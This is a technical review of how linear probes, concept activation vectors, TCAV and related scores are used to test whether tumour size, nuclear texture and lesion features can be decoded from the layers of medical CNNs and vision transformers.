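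Without a penalty, infinitely many sets of weights fit such data equally well. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, and smaller weights usually predict better on new images. In the retina experiment, adding the penalty raised R² for one measure of vessel width from 0.54 to 0.63 with flattened activations and from 0.73 to 0.81 with average pooling. Pooling alone helped more than the penalty alone. Graziani and colleagues needed a weaker penalty after pooling (*λ* = 1 instead of 10,000).

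Alain and Bengio also recommend reducing the activations to keep the probe small. The first layers of Inception v3, a CNN, output a few million numbers per image, and a single probe on them can take up several gigabytes. Besides pooling, they suggest keeping a fixed random subset of the numbers or projecting them onto a shorter vector.

Some researchers correct R² for the number of weights instead. With *n* images and *d* weights, the adjusted value is 1 − (1 − R²)(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *d* − 1). For nuclear area at the first layer of the breast tissue network, with 300 patches and 64 weights, the adjustment lowered R² from 0.34 to 0.16. The formula gives meaningless values when there are more weights than images, as in the network's later layers. Testing on unseen patients works with any number of weights, because a probe that has fitted noise will predict poorly for those patients.

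### Linear and nonlinear probes

Both standard probes are linear, so they can only add up weighted activations. This limits how well they can predict some shape labels. If one activation tracks a tumour's length and another its width, no weighted sum of the two equals the aspect ratio (length divided by width). A linear probe could still approximate the ratio, especially if other activations in the layer tracked it more directly.

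A small neural network used as a probe could learn to do the division itself, even if the diagnostic network never combines length and width. Nonlinear probes are therefore better for testing whether the information is present, but a linear probe's success is better evidence that later layers can easily use it.

Linear and nonlinear classifiers can give very different results on the same input. Muthyala and colleagues blurred an area of 8 × 8 pixels and cut out a window of 32 × 32 pixels around it. A CNN trained on these windows detected the blur almost perfectly, but a linear probe on the raw pixels could not detect it at all, because no weighted sum of the pixels separates blurred windows from unblurred ones.

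The choice of probe may matter less in the later layers of large networks. *MedProb* (2026) compared logistic regression with a small neural network as probes of two models that answer questions about medical images. Switching from logistic regression to the neural network changed average accuracy from 81.3% to 80.9% for one model and from 81.4% to 81.6% for the other. The neural network did worse on macro-F1, which weights rare and common answers equally. For the second model, macro-F1 fell from 82.3% to 71.3%, so the extra flexibility seems to have hurt performance on the rarer answers. These results may not carry over to ratios such as circularity, because the labels were answers to medical questions.

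### Scoring the probe

For binary labels, the most common score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It equals the probability that the probe gives a higher output to a randomly chosen positive image than to a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a probe for large tumours outputs 0.9 and 0.6 for two large tumours, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 for three small ones. Of the six pairs of one large and one small tumour, only the pair with outputs 0.6 and 0.7 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

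AUC measures only the ranking. To score the probe's actual decisions, researchers have to choose a threshold, such as 0.5, and count the correct answers. Plain accuracy is misleading when one label is rare. If 2% of nodules measure 15 mm or more, a probe that labels every nodule as small is 98% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the share of large nodules the probe gets right (here 0%) and the share of small ones (100%), which gives 50%, the same as guessing.

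For continuous labels, R² compares the probe's squared errors with those of always predicting the average:

R² = 1 − Σ (measured − predicted)² / Σ (measured − average)²

If three tumours measure 10, 20 and 30 mm and the probe predicts 12, 20 and 28 mm, the squared errors add up to 8. Always predicting the average, 20 mm, gives a total of 200, so R² is 1 − 8/200 = 0.96. On unseen patients R² can be negative, which means the probe did worse than always predicting the average would have.

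R² depends heavily on how much the tumours in the test set vary in size. If the three tumours measured 18, 20 and 22 mm and the probe made the same errors, it would predict 20 mm for all of them and R² would be 0. It therefore helps to report the typical error in millimetres next to R², particularly when comparing results from different hospitals.

With few test patients, any of these scores can be off by chance. A common way to estimate the uncertainty is the bootstrap, which draws a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. Muthyala and colleagues did this 1,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval for each AUC. If patients have several images, the bootstrap should draw patients, keeping all of each patient's images together. To compare two layers, it should use the same draws for both, because a set of difficult patients will lower both scores.

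### Drawing the layer curve

A layer curve needs a probe at every layer, but according to *Lost in the Hype* (2026), studies of medical models that process both images and text have typically probed only isolated layers.

To compare networks of different depths, Odonnat and colleagues express each block's position as a percentage, from 0% for the first block to 100% for the last. The seventh of 12 transformer blocks is then at 55%, close to the ninth of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, at 53%. Probes at similar depths may still receive vectors of different lengths. After average pooling, the vectors in ResNet-50 grow from 256 numbers in the early blocks to 2,048 in the last ones, while those in the smallest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues always have 768. A rise towards the end of the CNN's curve could therefore come partly from longer vectors. Projecting every layer onto the same number of dimensions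 would remove this difference but lose some information.

The highest test score on the curve is also biased upward. If 12 layers were equally good, one would still score highest by chance, and its score would overstate how good it is. Odonnat and colleagues call gains from picking the best place this way "oracle" gains, because finding that place requires the test scores. Choosing a single best layer on the validation patients and then reporting its test score avoids this bias. Interpreting the curve also requires comparison curves from control experiments, such as running the same probes on an untrained network.

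### From weights to a concept vector

The weights *w* of a fitted probe also give a direction in the layer's activation space. In a logistic probe, the boundary between "large" and "small" consists of all activations *a* for which *w*·*a* + *b* = 0. Subtracting this equation for any two points on the boundary, *a*₁ and *a*₂, gives *w*·(*a*₁ − *a*₂) = 0, so *w* is perpendicular to the boundary. A step along *w* raises the probe's output more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

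Dividing the weights by their length gives the concept vector, which has length 1. The weights (1.6, 0, 1.2) have length √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2, so the concept vector is (0.8, 0, 0.6). Kim and colleagues called this a concept activation vector (CAV). If the weights come from a regression on a continuous label, the vector is a regression concept vector, which Graziani and colleagues introduced in 2018. If the same three weights belonged to a ridge probe for diameter, moving one unit along the vector would raise the predicted diameter by 2 mm.

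If researchers standardised the activations before fitting the probe, they have to divide each weight by the standard deviation of its activation before computing the weight vector's length. Otherwise the vector does not match the scale of the network's original activations.

The best weights for predicting a feature can point in a different direction from the one in which the feature changes the activations. Suppose one activation equals size plus brightness and a second equals brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives size, so the best weights for predicting size are (1, −1). But if a tumour grows without getting brighter, only the first activation changes, so the feature's direction is (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the weights.

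*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) therefore calculates the vector differently. For a binary label, it subtracts the average activation for images without the feature from the average for images with it. For labels in general, it divides the covariance between each activation and the label by the variance of the label. In the example, this gives (1, 0), as long as size and brightness are unrelated in the images. If larger tumours tend to be brighter, the vector will include some brightness.

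They tested the method on features whose true direction they knew. For example, they added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and compared each image's activations with and without the timestamp. On three datasets, their vectors were closer to the true direction than a linear classifier's weights at all 13 convolutional layers of the network. The classifier's weights separated the two groups of images better. It therefore seems sensible to measure decodability with the fitted probe, but to check any sensitivity result with their vector as well.

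Using either kind of vector means assuming that a single direction can represent the feature. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) notes that researchers examine this assumption less often than linear separability. The assumption could fail for "irregular", for instance, if a network encoded spikes and indentations in different directions.

### Sensitivity, TCAV and bidirectional relevance

The sensitivity score measures how fast the network's output changes when the activation moves along the concept vector. Let *h*(*a*) be the malignancy score that the rest of the network computes from the activation *a* of the probed layer. The gradient ∇*h*(*a*) lists how fast this score changes with each entry of *a*, and the sensitivity score is its dot product with the concept vector *u*:

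*S* = ∇*h*(*a*)·*u*

With a gradient of (0.4, −0.1, 0.2) and the concept vector (0.8, 0, 0.6), the sensitivity is 0.32 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.44. A small step of 0.1 in the direction of "larger" would raise this image's malignancy score by about 0.044. If the sensitivity were negative, the step would lower the score. Sensitivity describes the effect of small changes to the activations and does not by itself establish anything about the diagnosis.

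Pooling complicates the calculation because the concept vector then has one entry per feature map, while each map in the layer has 49 positions. One can move the average along the concept vector by adding the same small step at every position. The sensitivity is then the sum of the dot products at all 49 positions. In a transformer, the result depends on which tokens the step changes. If the classifier uses only the CLS token, changing the patch tokens after the last block doesn't affect the output, so their sensitivity there is zero, even if a probe can predict size from them accurately.

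The other two scores summarise sensitivity over many images. Kim and colleagues' TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) score is the share of images in a class with a positive sensitivity. If five malignant images have sensitivities of 0.44, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and −0.02, the TCAV score for size is 4/5 = 0.8. A score near 1 means the feature almost always raises the output, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. A score of 0 is ambiguous because the feature could either always lower the output or have no effect.

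Even a random set of images produces a concept vector, and therefore a TCAV score. To guard against spurious scores, Kim and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a different set of random images. They accept the concept only if the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5 in a t-test.

More data makes the vector more stable. In tests with language models, *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that the vector's variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. However, *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that the TCAV score can remain unstable for features with almost no influence, because the score depends only on whether each sensitivity is above zero. In the example, changing one sensitivity from −0.02 to 0.02 would raise the score from 0.8 to 1.

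They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve that maps clearly negative sensitivities to nearly 0, clearly positive ones to nearly 1, and those near zero to about 0.5. A parameter, α, sets how steep the curve is. With α = 5, the five images score 0.73, and the same tiny change raises the score only to 0.75. Walker uses a simpler method, averaging the sensitivities, which gives 0.17 here.

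The bidirectional relevance score, *Br*, which Graziani and colleagues introduced together with regression concept vectors, also takes the size of the sensitivities into account, as well as how well the probe predicts the feature:

*Br* = R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

The five sensitivities have a mean of 0.174 and a standard deviation of 0.190. If the probe's R² is 0.6, then *Br* = 0.6 × 0.174/0.190 = 0.55. The score is negative when the feature lowers the output, which removes the ambiguity of a TCAV score of 0. *Concept attribution* reports a test in which a network had to tell handwritten ones from zeros. The area of the digit had a TCAV score of 0 and a *Br* of −1, meaning that a larger area made the network less likely to answer "one".

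*Br* can become extremely large when the sensitivities hardly vary. In the last layer before a linear classifier, the gradient of the raw score is the same for every image, so the standard deviation of the sensitivities is zero, *Br* is infinite, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

Researchers usually divide the *Br* of each feature by the largest absolute value among all the features they tested, so the top feature always scores 1 or −1, even if its influence is weak. For example, *Br* values of 0.55 for size and −1.10 for circularity become 0.5 and −1, but so would values of 0.055 and −0.11. Researchers can therefore use the scaled scores to rank features within one study, but not to tell whether size matters more in a CNN than in a transformer.

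## What have probes found in convolutional networks?

Linear probes on CNN activations have recovered the size and texture of cell nuclei, the width of blood vessels and the size of objects in photographs. They usually scored best in the middle or later layers. There is less evidence about whole tumours, for which researchers have mostly compared activations with texture measurements or radiologists' terms, often at a single layer.

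### Nuclear size and texture in breast tissue

The most detailed layer-by-layer scores come from a CNN that Graziani and colleagues trained in 2018 to tell tumour from normal tissue. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, on more than 40,000 patches of lymph node tissue. The network classified 92% of validation patches correctly.

The labels came from the separate set of 300 breast tissue patches with outlined nuclei. For each patch, the researchers averaged six measurements over the nuclei. Three described size and shape: area, eccentricity (how elongated a nucleus is) and the Euler number (the number of pieces minus the number of holes). The other three described texture. Contrast is high when neighbouring pixels differ strongly in brightness, correlation is high when a pixel's brightness predicts its neighbour's, and angular second moment (ASM)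 is high when the texture is uniform.

Graziani and colleagues concluded that the network's early layers had learned all of these measurements except eccentricity and the Euler number. Singh and colleagues' review fairly summarises the 2018 paper as finding that most of the relevant features, such as area and contrast, were present in the early layers. However, the scores that Graziani and colleagues published two years later in *Concept attribution* only partly support this claim. The table gives the R² scores for area and contrast, from the first convolution (conv1) to the start of the last group of blocks (res5a).

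| Label and method | conv1 | res2a | res2b | res2c | res3a | res4a | res5a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area, flattened | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Area, maximum pooling | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Area, average pooling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Contrast, flattened | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
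| Contrast, maximum pooling | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Contrast, average pooling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

With flattened activations, which the 2018 study used, the first layer reaches about two thirds of the best score for area and four fifths of the best score for contrast. With average pooling, the probe recovers neither from the first layer. Scores peak at res4a or res5a in every row, and the same holds for ASM and correlation. Area and contrast can therefore be partly decoded from the first layer if the probe keeps every position, but they are easier to decode from later layers.

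Even some of the early scores may be too high. Adjusting R² for the number of weights lowered the score for contrast with maximum pooling at conv1 from 0.24 to 0.04, and the score for ASM from 0.49 to 0.35.

Longer vectors are unlikely to explain the whole rise in scores with depth, because the scores rise with both pooled and flattened vectors. In this type of network, pooled vectors grow from 64 numbers at conv1 to 2,048 at res5a, while flattened vectors shrink from about 800,000 to about 100,000.

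The fitting method matters more. The probes in the table had no penalty on large weights. Without one, the score for ASM rose from 0.52 at res3a to 0.70 at res5a with maximum pooling, and from 0.28 to 0.62 with average pooling. When the researchers added a penalty to probes on pooled activations, ASM scored 0.64 at res3a and 0.71 at res5a. Much of the apparent gain between these two layers therefore came from the fitting method rather than the network.

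It is also unclear how much the network's training on tumours contributed to the results in the table. In *Concept attribution*, Graziani and colleagues write that they used the tumour images to fine-tune the network's decision layer. If all the other layers kept their ImageNet weights, the table shows what a network trained on photographs encodes about nuclei. Running the same probes on the original ImageNet network, and on one with random weights, would help settle this.

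Probes for eccentricity and the Euler number had low and unstable scores, so the researchers dropped both measures from the later analysis as unsuited to the task. The labels may explain the low scores. A solid nucleus always has an Euler number of 1, which leaves a probe almost nothing to predict, and averaging eccentricity over all the nuclei in a patch removes much of its variation. The researchers did recover eccentricity with a linear probe in a small network that read handwritten digits, with an R² of 0.86. The low scores for nuclei are therefore weak evidence that CNNs do not encode the shape of a single tumour.

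The features also differed in their influence on the tumour score. Probes recovered area and correlation about equally well in the later layers, but area had a scaled bidirectional relevance (*Br*) of only 0.10, compared with −1 for correlation.

### Vessel width in the retina

In the second medical experiment in *Concept attribution*, probe performance varied much less across layers. The experiment probed Inception V1, which graded retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. Trained on roughly 2,000 images, the probes predicted six measurements of how wide, curved and twisted the blood vessels were.

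With average pooling, the R² for the vessels' average width was 0.72 at the first convolution, 0.80 at the first of the network's larger blocks (Mixed3b) and 0.76 at the last. Five of the six measurements had their highest R² at Mixed3b.

The input probably explains this. The network received black-and-white maps of the vessels, traced by another CNN, instead of photographs of the retina. Even a simple filter responds differently to wide and narrow vessels in such a map. By contrast, the tissue network had to separate nuclei from their surroundings before their area could consistently affect its activations. A CNN that receives a whole mammogram must also separate a mass from its surroundings, so its curve for size may look more like the one for nuclei.

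### Object size in photographs

Size poses a particular problem for networks pretrained on photographs. Training on ImageNet rewards a network for ignoring size, because a bird has the same label whether it fills the picture or only a corner. In medical images, however, size can affect the diagnosis.

In *Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs*, Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues (2020) studied how a pretrained CNN encodes size. They defined an object's scale as the square root of the share of the image covered by a box around it, so an object whose box covers a quarter of the image has a scale of 0.5. They chose photographs in which objects naturally appeared at different sizes, because enlarging or shrinking an image leaves artefacts that a probe can use instead of the object's size.

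They probed mixed8, a deep layer of Inception v3 that earlier work had shown to encode scale. They averaged each of its 1,280 feature maps and fitted a linear regression to predict scale from the averages, using 220 photographs of albatrosses. On 220 other albatross photographs, R² was 0.87. They then used the Lasso, a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. R² was still 0.84 with only 40 of the maps, though no single map was enough.

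Part of this result may simply reflect the area each object covers, which average pooling picks up. To find out whether the network also encoded size in a more general way, the researchers tested the albatross probe on other objects:

| Test photographs | R² without penalty | R² with Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Albatrosses | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Kites (birds of prey) | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Racing cars | 0.09 | 0.56 |

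Andrearczyk and colleagues argue that a probe relying only on the area covered would not work on cars, because birds and cars activate different maps. They conclude that some maps encode size regardless of the object, and others only for certain classes. However, maps that respond to the background could also explain some of the transfer from birds to cars, since a larger object of any kind leaves less background visible.

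The penalty made no difference on new albatrosses, but it raised R² on cars from 0.09 to 0.56. A probe for tumour size can therefore do well on new patients with the same kind of tumour and still fail on another kind, even if the network encodes the size of both.

*On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs* (Graziani, Lompech and colleagues, 2021) is the main study of scale across layers. According to the research group's summary, medGIFT's *Paper on scale invariance in deep learning accepted in MAKE journal*, information about scale peaks in deep layers, and the network learns invariance to scale only in the final ones. The researchers used this finding to prune networks while keeping the features that vary with scale, which improved transfer to medical tasks where size matters.

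The tissue network showed no clear drop of this kind. Its scores for nuclear area stayed level or rose between res4a and res5a. But two more blocks follow res5a, so the table would not show a drop at the end of the network.

### Radiomics features in mammograms

Yeche, Harrison and Berthier (2019), in *UBS*, brought the regression method to radiology. Their concepts were radiomics features, which are measurements of brightness, shape and texture like those PyRadiomics computes. Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, explain that the aim was to find out which features mattered when a network classified masses and calcifications in mammogram patches.

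Yeche and colleagues also wanted to compare a feature's importance between layers, which is difficult because layers differ in size. For a random direction in a layer with *d* numbers, the typical sensitivity is the gradient's length divided by √*d*. That is about 1/8 of the gradient's length in a layer with 64 numbers and 1/45 in one with 2,048. If the gradients are equally long, a sensitivity that is ordinary in the smaller layer could be unusually high in the larger one.

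Their metric, UBS (unit ball surface sampling), is meant to remove this dependence on the layer. The name suggests that it compares the concept vector with random vectors of length 1.

According to Singh and colleagues, feature importance varied less from layer to layer in SqueezeNet, a compact CNN, than in a baseline CNN with three dense layers. SqueezeNet also performed better, and the review attributes this to its steadier importance scores. The comparison cannot establish that explanation, because the two networks differ in many other ways. UBS measures influence on the output, so even a full set of UBS scores would not show at which layer a radiomics feature is easiest to decode.

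### Radiologists' terms for liver lesions

Wang, Hamm and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable deep learning for liver tumor diagnosis*, studied a CNN that classified liver lesions on MRI scans. They collected the radiological features that commonly support each diagnosis from radiologists or written reports. They then measured how strongly the network's activations correlated with each feature, and used logistic regression to find which features the network detected poorly.

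The results also helped to identify mistakes, because the network's diagnosis was more likely to be correct when it was consistent with the features suggested by the activations. A radiologist could give a case more attention if the two disagree. Wang and colleagues treat the correlation as a measure of how well the network detects a feature, but it could also come from another property that often accompanies the feature.

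### Labelling single units

A probe combines many activations. Some researchers have instead tried to give each unit its own meaning. In a CNN, a unit usually means one feature map.

Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018), in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, asked two breast radiologists and a medical physicist to name such units. The researchers trained four CNNs (AlexNet, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152) on a public collection of 2,500 mammography studies. The networks learned only to predict whether a mammogram patch contained cancer, and their validation AUCs were between 0.86 and 0.89.

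The experts looked at the patches that activated each unit most strongly, with the active region highlighted. They described what the patches had in common and said whether that feature was associated with breast cancer. The researchers compared the descriptions of 134 units with BI-RADS. One unit in Inception-v3 responded to masses with spiculated edges, one in VGG-16 to large numbers of calcifications and one in ResNet-152 to architectural distortion (tissue pulled out of its normal pattern). Other units had no clear link to cancer or responded to mixtures, such as masses with calcifications. One responded to the chest muscle, which is not a BI-RADS finding.

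Wu and colleagues found that some units in networks trained only to recognise cancer respond most strongly to patterns radiologists recognise. They conclude that the networks use many BI-RADS categories, which goes further than their evidence. A unit with spiculated masses among the image patches that activate it most may not respond to most other spiculated masses, and the cancer score may hardly depend on that unit.

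The 134 units also cannot show how common such units are, because the researchers selected some of them for having top patches that contained mostly cancer. They examined only the last convolutional layer, plus the second-to-last in ResNet-152, because they expected earlier layers to contain mainly simple edge-like features. The study therefore cannot confirm that clinical features first appear in late layers.

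Prinzi, Militello and colleagues (2024), in *RAD4XCNN*, replaced radiologists' descriptions with computed measurements called radiomics features. They object that such descriptions, including those in the liver study, vary from one radiologist to another. Their method calculates the rank correlation between each deep feature (a number the network extracts from an image) and each of 474 radiomics features, then counts the pairs whose correlation is above a threshold. They applied it to a ResNet-50 that classified breast lesions on ultrasound. The network was 73% accurate on 115 lesions from a second hospital.

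Only five types of radiomics feature reached a correlation of 0.30: energy, total energy and three measures of non-uniformity in texture. Energy and total energy were the most prominent, with 15 correlations at a threshold of 0.30 but 2 at 0.45. The researchers conclude that CNN features overlap with measurements of known clinical meaning. They found no such correlations for a vision transformer.

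These correlations are fairly weak. Even at 0.45, one ranking accounts for only about 20% of the variation in the other. A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 deep features, which makes almost a million pairs. With around 200 lesions, a few pairs would pass 0.30 by chance, though hardly any would pass 0.45.

The five features also depend on size. Energy is the sum of the squared brightness values in the lesion, so it doubles if a lesion doubles in area but otherwise looks the same. The three non-uniformity measures roughly double too. Prinzi and colleagues relate energy to brightness, which radiologists consider on ultrasound, but part of the correlation may come from size.

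Size is probably not the whole explanation, because none of the shape features, which in PyRadiomics include area and diameter, reached 0.30. But the preprocessing may have weakened any correlation with size. The researchers cut out each lesion, shrank the larger cut-outs to 128 × 128 pixels and padded the smaller ones with black. The resulting images therefore preserved differences in size among small lesions but not among large ones.

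Studies of single units can also miss information that a probe would find. In the photographs of albatrosses, no single map was enough to predict scale, but a weighted sum of 40 maps predicted it well. A tumour's size or shape may therefore be decodable even if it correlates only weakly with each individual feature.

### What mammography training changes

The most recent evidence on this question comes from Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*. They automated the naming of units with Mammo-CLIP, a model that learned to match mammograms with radiology reports. The method has four steps:

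1. Mammo-CLIP scores how well each mammogram matches each of 763 words and phrases. Of these, 369 concern mammography and 394 do not.
2. The network under study processes the same mammograms, and the researchers record each unit's average activation for every image.
3. For each unit, the method takes the 100 mammograms with the highest activation and finds the phrase that fits them much better than it fits mammograms in general. This phrase becomes the unit's label.
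4. A concept counts as present in a layer if its similarity to the units reaches the layer's average similarity.

The researchers applied this to an early, a middle and a late layer of EfficientNet-B5, a CNN, using images from the public VinDr-Mammo collection. They tested two versions of the network, one trained only on ImageNet and one trained further on mammograms and reports.

The mammography version had higher average similarity scores and matched more concepts. Its strongest categories were consistently findings and their interpretation, while the ImageNet version had no stable pattern across layers. In its last layer, the ImageNet version matched concepts such as "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet". Across its layers, the mammography version matched 240 of the 369 mammography concepts (65%) but only 58 of the 394 other concepts (15%).

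Salahuddin and colleagues conclude that training on mammograms brings a CNN closer to the way radiologists work. However, their main comparison changes the labelling model as well as the network. They labelled the mammography version with Mammo-CLIP, but the ImageNet version with a general model whose image half was trained on photographs and text half on biomedical writing. Some of the ImageNet version's odd labels may therefore come from poor matching between images and phrases. The mammography version is also Mammo-CLIP's own image network, which probably makes its units easier for Mammo-CLIP to label.

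A reproduction published by Norsk Regnesentral, a Norwegian research institute, is consistent with this concern. It confirmed that clinically meaningful concepts emerge layer by layer in Mammo-CLIP's image network. But a ResNet-101 classifier for mammography showed weaker similarity and more concepts unrelated to mammography. The reproduction attributes this to the classifier not being trained on paired images and text. If so, training on mammograms alone may not be enough to produce the pattern that Salahuddin and colleagues found.

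Their fine-tuning experiments are easier to interpret because Mammo-CLIP did all the labelling. Fine-tuning the network to detect suspicious calcifications increased the number of calcification concepts in the middle and last layers. In the last layer, the number of concepts describing the form of calcifications rose from four to seven. The new ones included several benign types, such as "eggshell calcification", while "amorphous calcification", a form associated with cancer, disappeared. Fine-tuning for breast density slightly reduced the number of density concepts in the middle and last layers, and fine-tuning for masses made little difference. Learning a task therefore does not necessarily increase the number of related concepts this method detects.

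Some labels may reflect a single keyword instead of the whole phrase. All five top phrases for one unit contained "calcification", and a radiologist confirmed three of them in the unit's top images. But "stable calcification" means the calcification has not changed over time, which a single mammogram cannot show, and "secretory calcification" was not visible in the images.

Another unit seemed to detect breast implants, because four of its five top images contained one. Half of the 84 images in that test had implants, so five images picked at random would include at least four with implants 18% of the time. The last layer has many units, so some would reach four out of five by chance. However, four of this unit's five top phrases also mentioned implants.

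The mammography version missed 54 distinct concepts. Of these, 24 belong to ultrasound or MRI, so a mammography network would not be expected to learn them. Six concerned architectural distortion, a subtle sign of cancer that may have been rare in the training data. Wu and colleagues' experts found a unit for architectural distortion in ResNet-152, but the two results are compatible because the networks, images and labelling methods all differed.

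### Comparing depth across studies

In the studies with measured labels, size could be decoded from layers well before the end of a CNN, and the first convolution was not the best layer for decoding it. The best layer differed between studies. Probe performance for vessel width peaked in the first large block of the network, while Andrearczyk and colleagues found a strong signal for object scale 80% of the way through theirs.

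The position of the peak for nuclei is uncertain even within one study. *Concept attribution* describes its network as ResNet-101 but uses layer names that follow an implementation of ResNet-50. Nuclear area first reached 0.60 at res4a, which is the eighth block in both networks, but ResNet-101 has 33 blocks and ResNet-50 has 16. The block could therefore reasonably be called "early" only if the network was ResNet-101.

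Changing only the pooling method can alter a curve as much as using a different network. For the same nuclei and the same first layer, R² for area was 0 with average pooling and 0.34 with maximum pooling. The scale study used average pooling throughout, so its curve is not directly comparable with the tissue network's flattened or maximum-pooled curves. The penalty on large weights can also alter a curve by raising the scores of some layers much more than others.

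The labels also differ. Each photograph in the scale study contained one object, as a cropped mammogram contains one mass, whereas a tissue patch contains many nuclei. The scale study is therefore probably the better guide to how pooling behaves for a single tumour, even though its images are not medical.

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* counts the concepts in each layer, but the threshold for counting a concept differs between layers, so a layer with more concepts does not necessarily encode any one of them more clearly. The counts also do not measure how accurately the network encodes a feature, because a unit labelled "mass" may respond to masses of 8 mm and 40 mm alike.

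## What have probes found in transformers?

Probes of medical transformers have mostly predicted diagnostic classes, such as benign or malignant, rather than a tumour's size or shape. In several studies, probes worked best on a layer somewhat before the last, and probes on the CLS token often missed small lesions that probes on the patch tokens detected. No published study appears to have probed every layer of a diagnostic transformer with size and shape labels computed from tumour masks. The closest study compared such measurements with a single internal vector.

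### Why CNN results may not carry over

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared CNNs and transformers soon after transformers had begun to match CNNs on photographs. To compare two layers, they measured how similar every pair of images was in each layer, then how well the two sets of similarities agreed. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer's. The ResNet's upper half resembled about the next third, and the transformer's last layers did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet.

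Attention accounts for some of this difference. Each self-attention step runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Raghu and colleagues measured the average distance between a patch and the patches each head draws on. In the lowest layers, some heads drew mainly on neighbouring patches and others on patches all over the image. Because the two edges of a large mass can interact in a transformer's first block, the width of the mass may become decodable at a smaller relative depth than in a CNN.

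The mix of local and distant heads also depends on training. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet did not learn local heads in their lower layers. A transformer trained from scratch on a few thousand mammograms could therefore have a different layer curve from a foundation model with the same architecture.

Residual connections carry information forward by adding a block's input to its output. ResNets have them too, but in the transformers the part carried over was much larger relative to what each block added. In transformers trained without these connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. A feature that is decodable early may therefore stay decodable through more layers in a transformer than in a CNN, so probe accuracy would vary less across layers.

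The CLS token starts out identical for every image, so a probe on it before the first block can do no better than chance. In the first half of the network, the CLS token changed relatively little from block to block while the patch tokens changed a lot, and the reverse was true in the second half. A curve based on the CLS token will therefore probably rise later than one based on the patch tokens of the same network. Even in the final block, each patch token was most similar to its own part of the image, so the patch tokens may keep local detail that the CLS token lacks.

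### Small lesions in chest X-rays

Resizing alone can make a lesion hard to detect. If software shrinks a chest film 350 mm wide to 224 pixels, each pixel covers 1.56 mm. A 6 mm lesion then spans about 4 pixels, while a 16-pixel patch is 25 mm wide. The lesion fills less than 5% of the patch, and the same token also represents any ribs and blood vessels in that square. Lesions of 6 and 12 mm can both fit inside one patch, so the number of affected tokens would not distinguish them. Larger inputs help. At 518 pixels with 14-pixel patches, each patch is 9.5 mm wide.

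Besides testing artificial changes, Muthyala and colleagues probed real lesions in 3,543 chest X-rays of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Radiologists had drawn boxes around 347 calcifications, 955 nodules and 160 masses. The median box widths were 28, 45 and 147 pixels respectively, or about 10, 15 and 50 mm if each image covers 350 mm. Shrinking the images to 224 × 224 pixels would reduce these widths to 6, 10 and 32 pixels.

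The researchers probed the last layer of five frozen foundation models:

- RAD-DINO, pretrained on about 880,000 chest X-rays
- DINOv2-B/14, which has the same architecture but learned from 142 million natural images
- DINOv3 ViT-7B, a far larger network with 6.7 billion weights, pretrained on 1.69 billion natural images
- BiomedCLIP, pretrained on 15 million biomedical images with text
- MedSigLIP, pretrained on medical images with text (it has no CLS token, so they used its pooled output instead)

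In the first test, probes on the CLS token predicted whether an image contained a given type of lesion. They did worse on small lesions than on large ones in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and lesion type. For nodules, the probe on RAD-DINO had an AUC of 0.61 for the smaller half and 0.85 for the larger half.

In the second test, the probes had to distinguish the boxes around lesions from random regions of equal area in images without that type of lesion. The table compares the AUC of probes on the CLS token and probes on the average of the patch tokens overlapping the box ("local").

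| Model | Calcification, CLS | Calcification, local | Nodule, CLS | Nodule, local | Mass, CLS | Mass, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.801 | 0.946 | 0.836 | 0.964 | 0.862 | 0.991 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 0.658 | 0.928 | 0.724 | 0.900 | 0.562 | 0.948 |
| DINOv3 ViT-7B | 0.805 | 0.924 | 0.756 | 0.921 | 0.702 | 0.964 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.690 | 0.900 | 0.688 | 0.899 | 0.746 | 0.959 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.811 | 0.975 | 0.805 | 0.955 | 0.766 | 0.977 |

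Local probes scored highest in every case. Probes on the average of all the image's patch tokens beat those on the CLS token in 10 of the 15 cases but never scored above 0.841. Where the CLS probes had done worse on small lesions, the local probes did about equally well on small and large ones.

RAD-DINO gained the least from local pooling (0.13 on average) and DINOv2 gained the most (0.28). The two models differ mainly in their pretraining images, so architecture alone does not determine how much lesion information the CLS token holds. RAD-DINO may also have seen some of these X-rays during pretraining.

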